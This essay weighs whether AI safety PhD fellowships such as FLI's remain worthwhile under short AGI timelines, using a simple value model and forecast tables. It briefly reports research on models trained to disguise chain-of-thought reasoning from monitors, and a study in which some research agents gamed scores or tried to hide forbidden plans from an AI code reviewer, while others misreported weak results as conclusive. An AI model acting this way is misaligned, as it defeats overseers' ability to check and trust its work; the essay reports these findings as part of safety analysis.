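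Anwar and Jenner are on opposite sides of FLI's line on company jobs, but both have worked on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes as it works through a problem. A monitor reads this text for signs that the model is planning something harmful. In *Usman Anwar*, Anwar lists a 2026 paper on how training can teach a model to disguise its reasoning. He and his colleagues propose a training method to prevent that. They also find that a monitor can fail because it doesn't understand the reasoning, or because it understands the reasoning but still misjudges the answer.

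Anwar did this work as a PhD student at Cambridge, so a fellow doesn't need a job at Google to make progress on the problem. But only a company can decide to train its best model in a way that keeps the reasoning readable, and an employee has a better chance of influencing that decision than an outsider.

Some researchers get access without joining a company. Oesterheld works at Redwood on how well AI models reason about questions whose answers nobody can check, and has done much of this work with Anthropic. His job wouldn't trigger the pledge, because Redwood is a nonprofit. This exemption makes sense if FLI is mainly worried about money, since he gets no Anthropic stock from Redwood, but less sense if FLI is worried that safety research helps Anthropic compete, because his research could help Anthropic just as much from outside.

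The pledge is therefore easier to defend as a rule about conflicts of interest than as a response to net harm. If FLI were confident that these jobs make the world worse, it could refuse to fund anyone who planned to take one. Instead, it lets fellows take the job and give the money to a charity it approves, and that donation might do enough good to outweigh any harm from the job.

### How the pledge changes the bet

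The pledge makes the fellowship a longer-term bet for a fellow who wants to work at one of these companies. Treutlein and Jenner were doing safety research at leading companies within two and a half years of starting their PhDs. A student who starts in the fall of 2026, uses all five years of the fellowship and wants to keep a full company salary would have to wait until the fall of 2033 to join one.

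A fellow could spend the two years usefully in a postdoc or a job at Redwood or the UK AI Security Institute. But openings outside companies are limited. Universities hire few new professors in any one subject, nonprofits depend on donors, and many governments restrict jobs to their own citizens. If a fellow takes a weaker position for two years only to avoid the donation, the pledge has reduced the value of the training FLI paid for.

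In return, FLI may gain professors who can train more safety researchers, and independent researchers who can advise governments without an employer's interests in mind. Casper has written for the International AI Safety Report, which summarizes the evidence on AI risks for governments, and now teaches at a school of public policy. But company staff can also train people. Jenner has worked with more than a dozen junior researchers through MATS and other programs, some of them before he joined Google DeepMind.

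The pledge can also change who applies. A strong student with a funded offer from an American department gives up little by turning FLI down, and keeps the option of a company job at full pay. A student with no other funding for safety research may feel forced to accept. FLI could therefore lose some applicants who have plenty of choices and attract people who give up nothing by making the pledge because they never wanted a company job. Duan, who already works for a nonprofit on AI safety cooperation between China and other countries, may be one of them.

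There is no sign yet that the pledge shrank the program. The classes had become small well before the earliest known copy of the pledge, though FLI hasn't published the number of applicants for 2026. If most applicants are as strong as the reviewer in *An appraisal of the Future of Life Institute AI existential* found, FLI could lose many of them and still fill such small classes.

The US government's CyberCorps program pays for students to study cybersecurity and requires them to work in government afterwards, usually for as long as the scholarship lasted, or repay the money. The government gets a specific return, and students know when their obligation ends. Under FLI's pledge, fellows agree to avoid certain employers but have to find other jobs where they can use their training.

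## How much of a fellowship's value survives if advanced AI arrives soon?

A PhD fellowship keeps about a fifth of its value if human safety research has a median of three useful years left. With a median of ten years it keeps a little over half, and with 24 years almost four fifths. These figures come from a simple model with illustrative inputs, and they are better for comparing kinds of grants than for valuing a single grant.

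### A model with a deadline

The model counts the research that a fellowship leads to and gives less weight to research that may come too late:

value = sum over years *t* of *S*(*t*) × *q*(*t*)

Here *q*(*t*) is the fellow's expected output in year *t*, and *S*(*t*) is the chance that safety research by people can still affect the outcome in that year. The chance falls over time as

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*m*)

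where *m* is the median number of years left. If *m* is 3, the chance is 50 percent after three years, 25 percent after six and 12.5 percent after nine. This is the same as assuming a constant risk that time runs out, of about 21 percent a year when *m* is 3, 7 percent when it is 10 and 3 percent when it is 24.

Suppose a fellow produces 0.2 arbitrary units of research in the first year of a PhD, then 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, for a total of 3 over five years. After the PhD, the fellow has a 60 percent chance of staying in the field and producing 1.5 units a year for ten years, so the expected output is 0.9 units a year, or 9 in total. If advanced AI doesn't arrive during those 15 years, the fellowship is worth an expected 12 units, three quarters of which come after the PhD.

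The last column of the table shows the value of paying a trained researcher for five years, with output of 1.5 units a year from the start.

| Median years left (*m*) | Student, in training | Student, after training | Student, total | Share after training | Trained researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 3.0 | 9.0 | 12.0 | 75% | 7.5 |
| 24 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 9.4 | 71% | 6.9 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 6.8 | 65% | 6.1 |
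| 3 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 42% | 4.0 |

A short deadline mostly reduces the value of a fellow's later career. When *m* is 3, work after the PhD loses almost nine tenths of its value, while work during the PhD loses a little over half. Cook and Corlouer's spending model didn't include a training delay, so it couldn't capture this difference.

The model leaves out the students a fellow may later supervise, so its estimate is too low for fellows who become professors, at least when *m* is large. It also gives a unit of research the same value whenever it is done, although Ord expected targeted work to be worth more close to the danger.

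### When is a trained researcher the better choice?

The trained researcher is worth more if *m* is below about 7.7 years, and the student is worth more if it is above that. If *m* is 3 years, even a three-year appointment like FLI's postdoctoral fellowship would produce 2.9 units before it ended, more than the PhD student's total.

This comparison leaves out cost. Employing a trained researcher for five years at FLI's postdoctoral rates would cost $450,000, assuming the research fund is paid yearly. A PhD student would cost $350,000 to $450,000 if tuition averaged $20,000 to $40,000 a year. At $350,000, the PhD gives more research per dollar once *m* is above about 4.6 years. A trained researcher at an AI company's pay would cost far more.

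The comparison also leaves out whether the researcher would have done the same work without the fellowship. Someone with a doctorate and a record in AI safety has a good chance of finding another funder. With *m* at 3, a 41 percent chance of finding one would cancel the trained researcher's advantage, provided the student could not have entered the field without the fellowship. Many of FLI's students probably could have, though, so the same discount applies to them.

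### Changing the assumptions

The next table shows how much the result depends on the fellow's behavior. "Break-even" is the value of *m* at which the student and the trained researcher tie.

| Assumption about the student | *m* = 3 | *m* = 10 | *m* = 24 | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 2.3 | 6.8 | 9.4 | 7.7 years |
| 90% chance of staying in the field | 2.8 | 9.0 | 12.7 | 4.7 years |
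| 30% chance of staying | 1.8 | 4.6 | 6.0 | None |
| Fast start (0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5) | 3.3 | 8.4 | 11.2 | 4.3 years |
| Slow start (0, 0, 0.4, 0.7, 1.0) | 1.8 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 10.6 years |

Retention matters most when there is plenty of time. If *m* is 24, raising the chance of staying from 30 to 90 percent more than doubles the fellowship's value. If *m* is 3, the same change raises the value by only about half. With a 30 percent chance of staying, the student and the trained researcher would tie at 7.5 units if there were no deadline, so any deadline puts the trained researcher ahead.

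The first class suggests that 60 percent may be too low. Four years later, seven of its eight PhD students are known to be in safety research or close to it, though the group is small and the period short. FLI might count differently, given its view of jobs at the leading AI companies. If those jobs and the one fellow whose position is unclear count for nothing, only three of the eight remain. At that rate, the student doesn't overtake the trained researcher until *m* reaches about 24 years. FLI's view would also imply subtracting for harm, which would push the break-even later still.

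Early output matters more if advanced AI arrives soon. The slow start is like a student who spends two years on courses, and the fast start is like one who arrives with research experience. Casper and Jin published soonest and were probably nearer the fast start, while Jenner's record fits the original inputs better.

AI tools could change the output of both students and trained researchers, but nobody knows by how much. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), of the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario *AI 2027*, collected estimates of how much faster AI makes programmers in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. At the low end, a study by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, found that programmers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI. METR thought this was an underestimate, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. At the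 high end, Anthropic's staff reported working an average of 4 times as fast in an April 2026 survey. Kokotajlo's median estimate was 2 times.

If AI tools double everyone's research output from the first year, both totals double and the break-even point stays the same. If the gain keeps growing, it favors the student, whose output comes later. With *m* at 3, output per researcher would have to grow by about 15 percent a year, or roughly eightfold over 15 years, for the student to catch up.

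Growth like that may not last, because better tools also bring the deadline closer. In Kokotajlo's simplest forecast, the gain from AI (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months. Programmers who now work twice as fast with AI would work 20 times as fast after a little over four doublings, in May 2028. He thinks that at about that point a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. A fellow who began in 2026 would by then have had the improving tools for less than two years.

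AI could also affect beginners differently from experts. A first-year student who can hand the programming to an AI agent may get results sooner, as in the fast start. But if professors give agents the small projects that students used to learn from, the slow start is more realistic.

### AGI and the end of useful human research

A forecast of AGI doesn't give *m* directly, because AGI could arrive years apart from the date when human safety research stops mattering. Human research could stop mattering before AGI arrives. An AI system may be able to take over AI research before it can match the best lawyers and accountants, and a company may use it internally for some time before selling it. People might also make irreversible choices, such as giving AI systems control of important infrastructure, before anyone agrees that AGI exists.

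In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, distinguishes several of these dates, including when a particular capability arrives, when AI research no longer needs people, and the "point of no return", after which human decisions can't change the result. The point of no return is closest to the model's deadline, but most forecasters predict capabilities, which are easier to define and check.

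Human research could also stay useful after AGI. People may still need to check safety work that AI systems produce, especially if they don't trust those systems. Governments could restrict how companies use AGI or stop them from building anything more capable.

Some human safety researchers could still be useful after AI reaches two milestones defined by the AI Futures Project. An AI company has an "automated coder" when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. It has a "superhuman AI researcher" when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Under both definitions, people and AI together could still do better than AI alone.

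### What forecasts imply for *m*

The table treats each milestone as the end of useful human research and counts years from fall 2026, rounded to whole numbers. The forecasts depend on different conditions, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.

| Forecast | Milestone | Median date | *m* | Student | Trained researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | AGI | 2050 | 24 | 9.4 | 6.9 |
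| Metaculus, October 2026 | First general AI system | November 2030 | 4 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2030 | 3 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2029 | 2 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

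The longest forecast uses the most demanding definition of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

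The panel's experts gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, their median year is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, gave a median of 2047. Including the 20 percent chance of no agreement this century would move the experts' median to the late 2050s, by rough interpolation.

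In late October 2026, the median forecast for the first general AI system was November 2030 on Metaculus, a forecasting website that FLI's Anthony Aguirre helped found. The middle half of the forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036. According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the question, the system must reliably pass a two-hour conversation test with judges who are trying to expose it. The original question also requires it to assemble a complicated model car, so a system could replace human AI researchers well before it qualifies.

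Other Metaculus forecasts also illustrate how little can be inferred about *m* from the label "general AI". Users expected a "weakly general" AI in September 2027 and the first superintelligence about 28 months after that. Adding the two medians puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before their date for the first general AI system. Medians don't strictly add up this way, and far fewer people answered the question about superintelligence.

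The choice of gap can reverse the ranking. If human safety research stays useful for four years after Metaculus's date, *m* is 8 and the student leads by 5.9 units to 5.8. If it stops being useful a year before that date, *m* is 3 and the trained researcher is far ahead.

### How quickly the forecasts have moved

The AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward three times in 2026. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, Kokotajlo moved his median to November 2027 and Lifland moved his to January 2030.

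The biggest change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their main new evidence was a METR report estimating that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times). METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had given less than a 4 percent chance of an AI-driven speed-up this large by November.

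Outsiders can't fully check that evidence. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important data, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions covered the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Such bottlenecks could keep human researchers useful for longer. Mowshowitz accepts the general finding but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 percent. He would be surprised, though, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless someone had slowed development down.

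The main case for a longer *m* is based on how companies use AI for real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that tests favor tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. He finds that the length of task AI can reliably complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than popular forecasts predicted. He uses little data from Anthropic, while METR studied only Anthropic, so both may be right about the companies they studied. Naam's evidence is a good reason to doubt that *m* is as low as 1, but it doesn't justify returning to the panel's estimate of 24 years.

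Recent evidence also suggests that the panel's forecasts are too slow. In its spring survey, experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80 percent reliability. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said AGI was five to ten years away. He now expects it in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

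But forecasts have moved in both directions. In February 2025, the median on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030. By that October it had moved to June 2033, and a year later it was back in 2030. Counted from the day of each forecast, *m* went from about five years to almost eight and then to four. The October 2025 figure was almost exactly the break-even point, so a funder who relied on Metaculus would have had no clear preference when FLI was taking applications for the class of 2026. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) found a similar pattern among individual forecasters, nearly all of whom lengthened their timelines in 2025 and shortened them in early 2026.

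The AI Futures Project's latest forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Kokotajlo and five co-authors have proposed a slowdown that would stretch the move to superintelligence from one year to perhaps a decade, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If a slowdown raised *m* from 1 to 10, a PhD fellowship starting this fall would be worth 6.8 units instead of 0.4.

### What if the funder can't choose a forecast?

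A funder who is unsure about *m* should average each grant's value across the plausible forecasts rather than pick one. If *m* is equally likely to be 3 or 24 years, the student is worth 5.8 units on average and the trained researcher 5.4. The student comes out ahead even though the combined median is only about seven years, which is below the break-even point, because a long future adds more to the student's value than a short one takes away.

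In this example, the student is the better choice if the funder gives the 24-year forecast at least 40 percent of the weight. If the other forecast is *m* = 1, about 30 percent is enough, because neither grant achieves much in a single year.

The model's curve can hide this kind of uncertainty. With *m* at 3, it leaves only a 10 percent chance that human research still matters after ten years. In August, Lifland's median for an automated coder was a little over three years away, but he gave a 10 percent chance that it would arrive after October 2070. The table understates the value of a PhD for a forecaster with a range that wide.

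### The classes of 2022 and 2026

The fellows who started in the fall of 2022 have already done more than four years of research, and that work counts however soon advanced AI arrives. In the model, each had produced 2.0 units by the fall of 2026. The table adds what such a fellow can still be expected to produce and compares the total with the expected output of a student starting in 2026.

| *m*, from fall 2026 | 2022 fellow, so far | 2022 fellow, still to come | 2022 fellow, total | 2026 fellow, total |
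|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 6.8 |
| 24 | 2.0 | 8.5 | 10.5 | 9.4 |

If advanced AI is 24 years away, a fellowship that starts in 2026 is worth only slightly less than one that started in 2022. If it is three years away, the 2026 fellowship is worth less than half as much, mainly because the fellow is still training during the years when research is most likely to matter.

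The 2022 fellows have probably done better than the model's estimate, since several were productive early and some moved into full-time safety jobs before five years were up. A fellow who left after two and a half years and then worked at the full rate would have produced about 3.2 units by the fall of 2026, compared with 2.0 in the model. Treutlein and Jenner followed roughly this path.

The PhD also looked like a better choice when FLI picked the first class. The earliest of the three AGI medians that Cook and Corlouer considered that year was 2030, eight years away. Even if human research stopped mattering then, the student would have come out slightly ahead of the trained researcher.

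A five-year PhD that begins in the fall of 2026 ends in 2031. The chance that human safety research still matters then is 87 percent if *m* is 24, 71 percent if it is 10, 31 percent if it is 3, and 3 percent if it is 1. If *m* is 3, the chance falls to 20 percent by the fall of 2033, when the pledge would let such a fellow join a leading AI company at full pay.

Some members of the 2026 class won't need five years to become useful. Duan, for example, has already worked in the field and is closer to the trained researcher than to the average new student. Fellows can also leave early. With *m* at 3, a fellow who quits after two years and spends the next ten in a safety job is worth 3.7 units, compared with 3.0 for one who finishes the PhD first.

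## Should a funder who expects advanced AI soon still pay for PhDs?

The answer depends on how sure the funder is that advanced AI will come soon. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that people still have decades of useful safety research ahead of them. A new PhD student is then worth about four fifths as much as a trained researcher and costs less, so some PhDs are still worth funding. If the chance is only 10 percent, the money does more good if it goes to people who can already do research, including students near the end of their degrees.

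### Would the degree end too late?

A student who starts a PhD now may finish after people or AI systems have made the decisions that matter most. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, by someone who quit a PhD on AI safety in Germany, warns that the degree takes three to seven years depending on the country. It advises people who mainly want skills or credibility to consider going straight into safety work. A fellow who began in fall 2026 will be in the second year in March 2028, when OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher (*Research acceleration*, 2026).

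Toby Ord gave the best reply in March 2026, when he listed completing a PhD and training students among the things that take several years to bring benefits but can still be worth doing. He uses the example of a book, which he thinks needs about five years to have an effect. He gives a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, so the book keeps 80 percent of its expected value. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date for its arrival is 2038, and his 80 percent range runs from three to a hundred years away.

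A PhD loses more value than a book, because most of a fellow's career comes after the fifth year. But a one in five risk every five years implies a median of about 15 years, roughly twice the break-even point between a student and a trained researcher in the earlier model. A funder who shares Ord's forecast should therefore keep paying for PhDs. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, Ord still thought transformative AI was probably a decade away. However, the interview predates that summer's main experiments on automated research, and forecasters moved their dates forward in the fall.

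Ord's reply works only for people who accept something like his forecast. One commenter on his essay gave a 25 percent chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and a 50 percent chance within five. At those odds, a five-year PhD started now has a 50 percent chance of ending too late. The commenter also argued that work aimed at an early arrival usually stays useful if AI comes later, but that this is less true the other way round.

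PhD students produce some research early, as FLI's first class did, and those papers reduce the funder's loss if advanced AI arrives before the students finish. But a trained researcher would usually produce more in the same time.

### What can AI agents already research?

Another argument against funding new PhDs is that AI may replace junior researchers first. Supervisors usually give beginners small, well-defined projects, and AI agents are best at those.

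OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the agents in its research organization were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) points out that this figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

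The agents still need a lot of help. Over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The measurements are preliminary and OpenAI's own, and it used an AI system to decide which tasks had succeeded.

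A study from Anthropic is more directly about the kind of work FLI funds. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether agents could find ways to train bad behavior out of language models. They chose ten problems, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. For each one, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeated the same cycle:

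1. It read a shared survey of earlier research and the results so far.
2. It chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. Another AI system checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model or training on test data.
4. The agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result for the other agents to see.

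The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share achieved = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

If a model was honest 60 percent of the time and training raised that to 80 percent, the method achieved half of the possible improvement. The researchers took the geometric mean of these shares across three to five tests, so a method that made no improvement on one test scored zero overall. They also excluded methods that made the model significantly worse at math, general knowledge or following instructions.

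On all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 percent on a simulated audit of the ten problems, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training.

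The comparison with people matters most for fellowships. Chen and colleagues asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the ten problems and gave each person up to eight hours. The researchers averaged 2.5 years of experience in AI safety, about as much as a PhD fellow has halfway through the degree. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

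Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the conditions were uneven. The agents could test and improve their ideas, while the people had to submit theirs untested. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both improved the model and kept its other abilities intact, which a day of experiments might have fixed. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck raised it somewhat.

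In a second test, which is harder to dismiss, the researchers started 30 runs from human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. For problems like these, a student's suggestion of where to start seems to add little.

### Where do the agents fail?

Agents did much worse when they had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. The questions were how to control the personas that language models adopt, and how to detect when new data in a table differ from the data a model has learned from. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, additional money for computing and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded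 the results as they would a conference submission.

They rejected both agents' papers, which scored 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents, also built on Claude Opus 4.8, had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their literature reviews impressed the authors. They had also begun with ideas similar to the authors'. But they dropped the most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments and wrote up the negative results as if these settled the question. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

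The agents also had other AI systems review their drafts. These reviewers raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, but the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems.

The test covered only two papers, a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test on more papers with newer models, so the result may not hold for long. Still, the scores were so low that bias alone probably doesn't explain them.

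The two studies used the same model, and their findings are compatible. Agents can search through hundreds of methods when someone has already built a reliable test, but they are poor at choosing a question, noticing that an approach has failed and judging whether the evidence is good enough. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar division of labor, in which people choose or build the tests, agents look for promising methods and people refine those methods.

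People also have to check the agents' work. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted the same method to get a luckier score, but some tried to hide a forbidden plan from the AI system that reviewed their code. None of the cheating affected the methods the study reported. Cheating would be harder to catch in research without a clear test. Aleksandr Bowkis and three co-authors, whom the study cites, argue that automating such research can be dangerous because people may miss the errors.

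This is a good argument for training people, and a PhD trains the right skill. Adam Gleave, a safety researcher with a PhD, argues in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* that the alternatives are usually much worse at preparing people to lead research, though he adds that most jobs in the field don't require a PhD. Even *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* says the degree is a good way to build "research taste", because students have ideas, watch them fail and slowly get better at judging the next ones.

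But developing research judgment takes years, and agents may learn it sooner. If OpenAI meets its March 2028 target, a student who started in 2026 will have had only a year and a half to develop better judgment than the agents. Until then, people who already have research experience will do most of the checking. The need for human judgment is therefore a reason to fund new PhDs only if it lasts into the 2030s.

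### Can university research keep up?

Universities' limited computing power and access to leading models are a bigger handicap if advanced AI arrives soon. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, an older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that if AGI comes soon, it will probably be something like today's leading models, which are the models universities find hardest to study.

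AI agents have widened the gap. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay. FLI's $10,000 research fund would cover about 16 days at that rate. Researchers in the top tenth each used more than $7,000 a day, which would exhaust the fund on the second day.

Much useful safety research is far cheaper than that. A commenter on *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* calls the lack of computing power a "medium-sized deal". Academics can show that an idea works on a small model and let someone with more money try it on a large one. Chen and colleagues' experiments support this. Each method needed half an hour on one processor, which a university group can afford, and the best ones also worked on larger models. Students can also study how small models work internally or build new tests, which the automated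 researchers need.

Even if a student's idea works, a company still has to adopt it. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* argues that most academic papers have no effect outside academia, partly because academics don't know which problems are urgent inside companies. A funder could reduce this problem by choosing students whose advisers already work with AI developers or government institutes, and by raising the research fund. Doubling FLI's $10,000 fund would increase the combined cost of a year's stipend and research money by only a fifth.

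### Does a long timeline make up for being unlikely?

A funder who expects advanced AI soon might still pay for PhDs because the PhDs would do so much good if the forecast is wrong. A simple example shows how much more good they would have to do.

Suppose the funder gives an 80 percent chance to a short scenario, in which useful human research has a median of three years left, and a 20 percent chance to a long one, with a median of 24. The earlier model gives these expected values, in the same arbitrary units:

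- New PhD student: 0.8 × 2.3 + 0.2 × 9.4 = 3.7
- Trained researcher for five years: 0.8 × 4.0 + 0.2 × 6.9 = 4.6

The trained researcher is ahead, but each unit of research might matter more in the long scenario, for example because the field has had time to work out which problems are important. The table shows how much more it would have to matter for the two grants to be equally valuable.

| Chance of the short scenario | Value of research in the long scenario, relative to the short one, for a tie |
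|---|---|
| 50% | About 0.7 times |
| 60% | About the same |
| 80% | About 2.7 times |
| 90% | About 6 times |

The available estimates don't support a factor as high as 2.7. Forethought compared futures in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. Assuming people avoid an AI takeover, it estimated that the 2035 future is 30 to 50 percent better than the 2027 one, partly because a slower transition makes it less likely that a few people seize power. It also estimated that the 2035 future is 55 to 90 percent better than the 2045 one, mainly because it expects authoritarian governments to have more influence by 2045.

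Together these estimates imply that preventing a takeover is worth about a fifth less in the 2045 case than in the 2027 case. Forethought also thinks people who can start work immediately can reduce the risk of takeover more if AI comes early, when fewer others are working on it. These are rough estimates from a note Forethought published for feedback, but they count against justifying PhDs by their influence in a distant future. An exception is research on how to improve the future once people have avoided a takeover, which Forethought thinks has the most influence if AI is more than ten years away. A PhD on how to keep AI from concentrating power would therefore be easier to justify than most technical projects.

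A lower cost strengthens the case for the PhD more than extra influence does. At the lower of the earlier cost estimates for a PhD, the student produces slightly more per dollar than the trained researcher even if the short scenario has an 80 percent chance, but at 90 percent the trained researcher produces more.

Trained researchers may also be hard to find. Forethought expects that if AI comes soon, a shortage of skilled people will limit safety work more than a shortage of money. A funder with a large endowment might then have no good researcher to hire instead of the student. But if AI comes that soon, a new student won't relieve the shortage either.

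Neglect of slow projects could also favor funding PhDs. Ord suspects that people who work on AI risk undervalue projects that need five years or more, because so many of them are preparing for advanced AI to arrive early. If so, an extra dollar for slow projects may do more good than usual. In the 80 percent example, it would have to do only about 1.2 times as much good for the student to catch up, before counting the difference in cost.

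It isn't clear that PhDs are neglected in this way. Students have fewer specialized funders to turn to, with Open Philanthropy's AI fellowship apparently over and FLI's closed to applications, but universities pay for large numbers of PhDs in computer science. One researcher who replied to *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* called the degree the easiest research funding to get for someone without a PhD. Nobody seems to have measured how the field divides its effort between preparing for advanced AI to arrive early and preparing for it to arrive late. Ord says the full picture is hard to know, and Delaney suggests such a study in *What timelines to act on*.

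Delaney gives arguments on both sides and leans slightly toward preparing for an early arrival. He suggests planning around the date by which a forecaster gives AI a 30 percent chance of arriving, not the median. In the earlier model, a funder with a median of ten years would then plan for AI to arrive in about five, just as a new PhD student finishes. One of his reasons is that switching from short-term plans to long-term ones is easier than the reverse. He makes an exception for work that has to happen in sequence, such as building a community, and training researchers is partly work of that kind.

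A deliberate slowdown would also give students more time. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said he hopes the industry slows down and has called for mandatory safety rules. But a funder who expects a median of one year until advanced AI without a slowdown, and ten years with one, should prefer the student only if a slowdown is more than 60 percent likely.

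OpenAI's experience suggests that partial measures won't delay advanced AI by much. In August it restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, because of the model's possible hacking abilities. The computing power used for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent the following week, but researchers moved to other models, and that work offset about 85 percent of the drop. A slowdown would have to cover much more than one model to give a student several extra years.

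### What have researchers told students?

Most of the advice to students is less absolute than its titles suggest. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* recommends first trying for a job at a safety organization or company, or joining a short fellowship, but accepts that a PhD can be the best option for someone who can't get in. It also suggests that a PhD may add a person to the field. A safety organization would probably fill its vacancy with another safety researcher anyway, while a student may take a university place that would otherwise go to someone with no interest in safety.

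The author recommends treating a PhD as a trial rather than a commitment to finish. The author planned from the start to review the choice later, and left after becoming unhappy and losing faith in the work. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* also tells students they can leave if a better opportunity comes up or if they think time is short. It warns, though, that leaving may upset the adviser and so harm the safety community. A professor who loses a student this way may be less willing to take the next one.

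*Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* gives more weight to whether the program suits the student than to timelines, because people differ so much in how well they do in a PhD. That is sensible advice for an individual, but it doesn't settle the question for a funder, who chooses among many applicants and can look for people who are both well suited and quick to produce research.

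Some students have left university early because of AI. According to Futurism's *AGI In the Sky* (2025), Alice Blair enrolled at MIT as an undergraduate in 2023 and left because she was afraid AGI would cause human extinction before she could graduate. She became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety. Also in 2025, a commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *How do I plan my life in a world with rapid AI* strongly discouraged almost anyone who wants an influential career from dropping out of college without an excellent alternative. The commenter argued that AI could make degrees a more valuable signal, because employers will find it harder to tell applicants apart with work tests.

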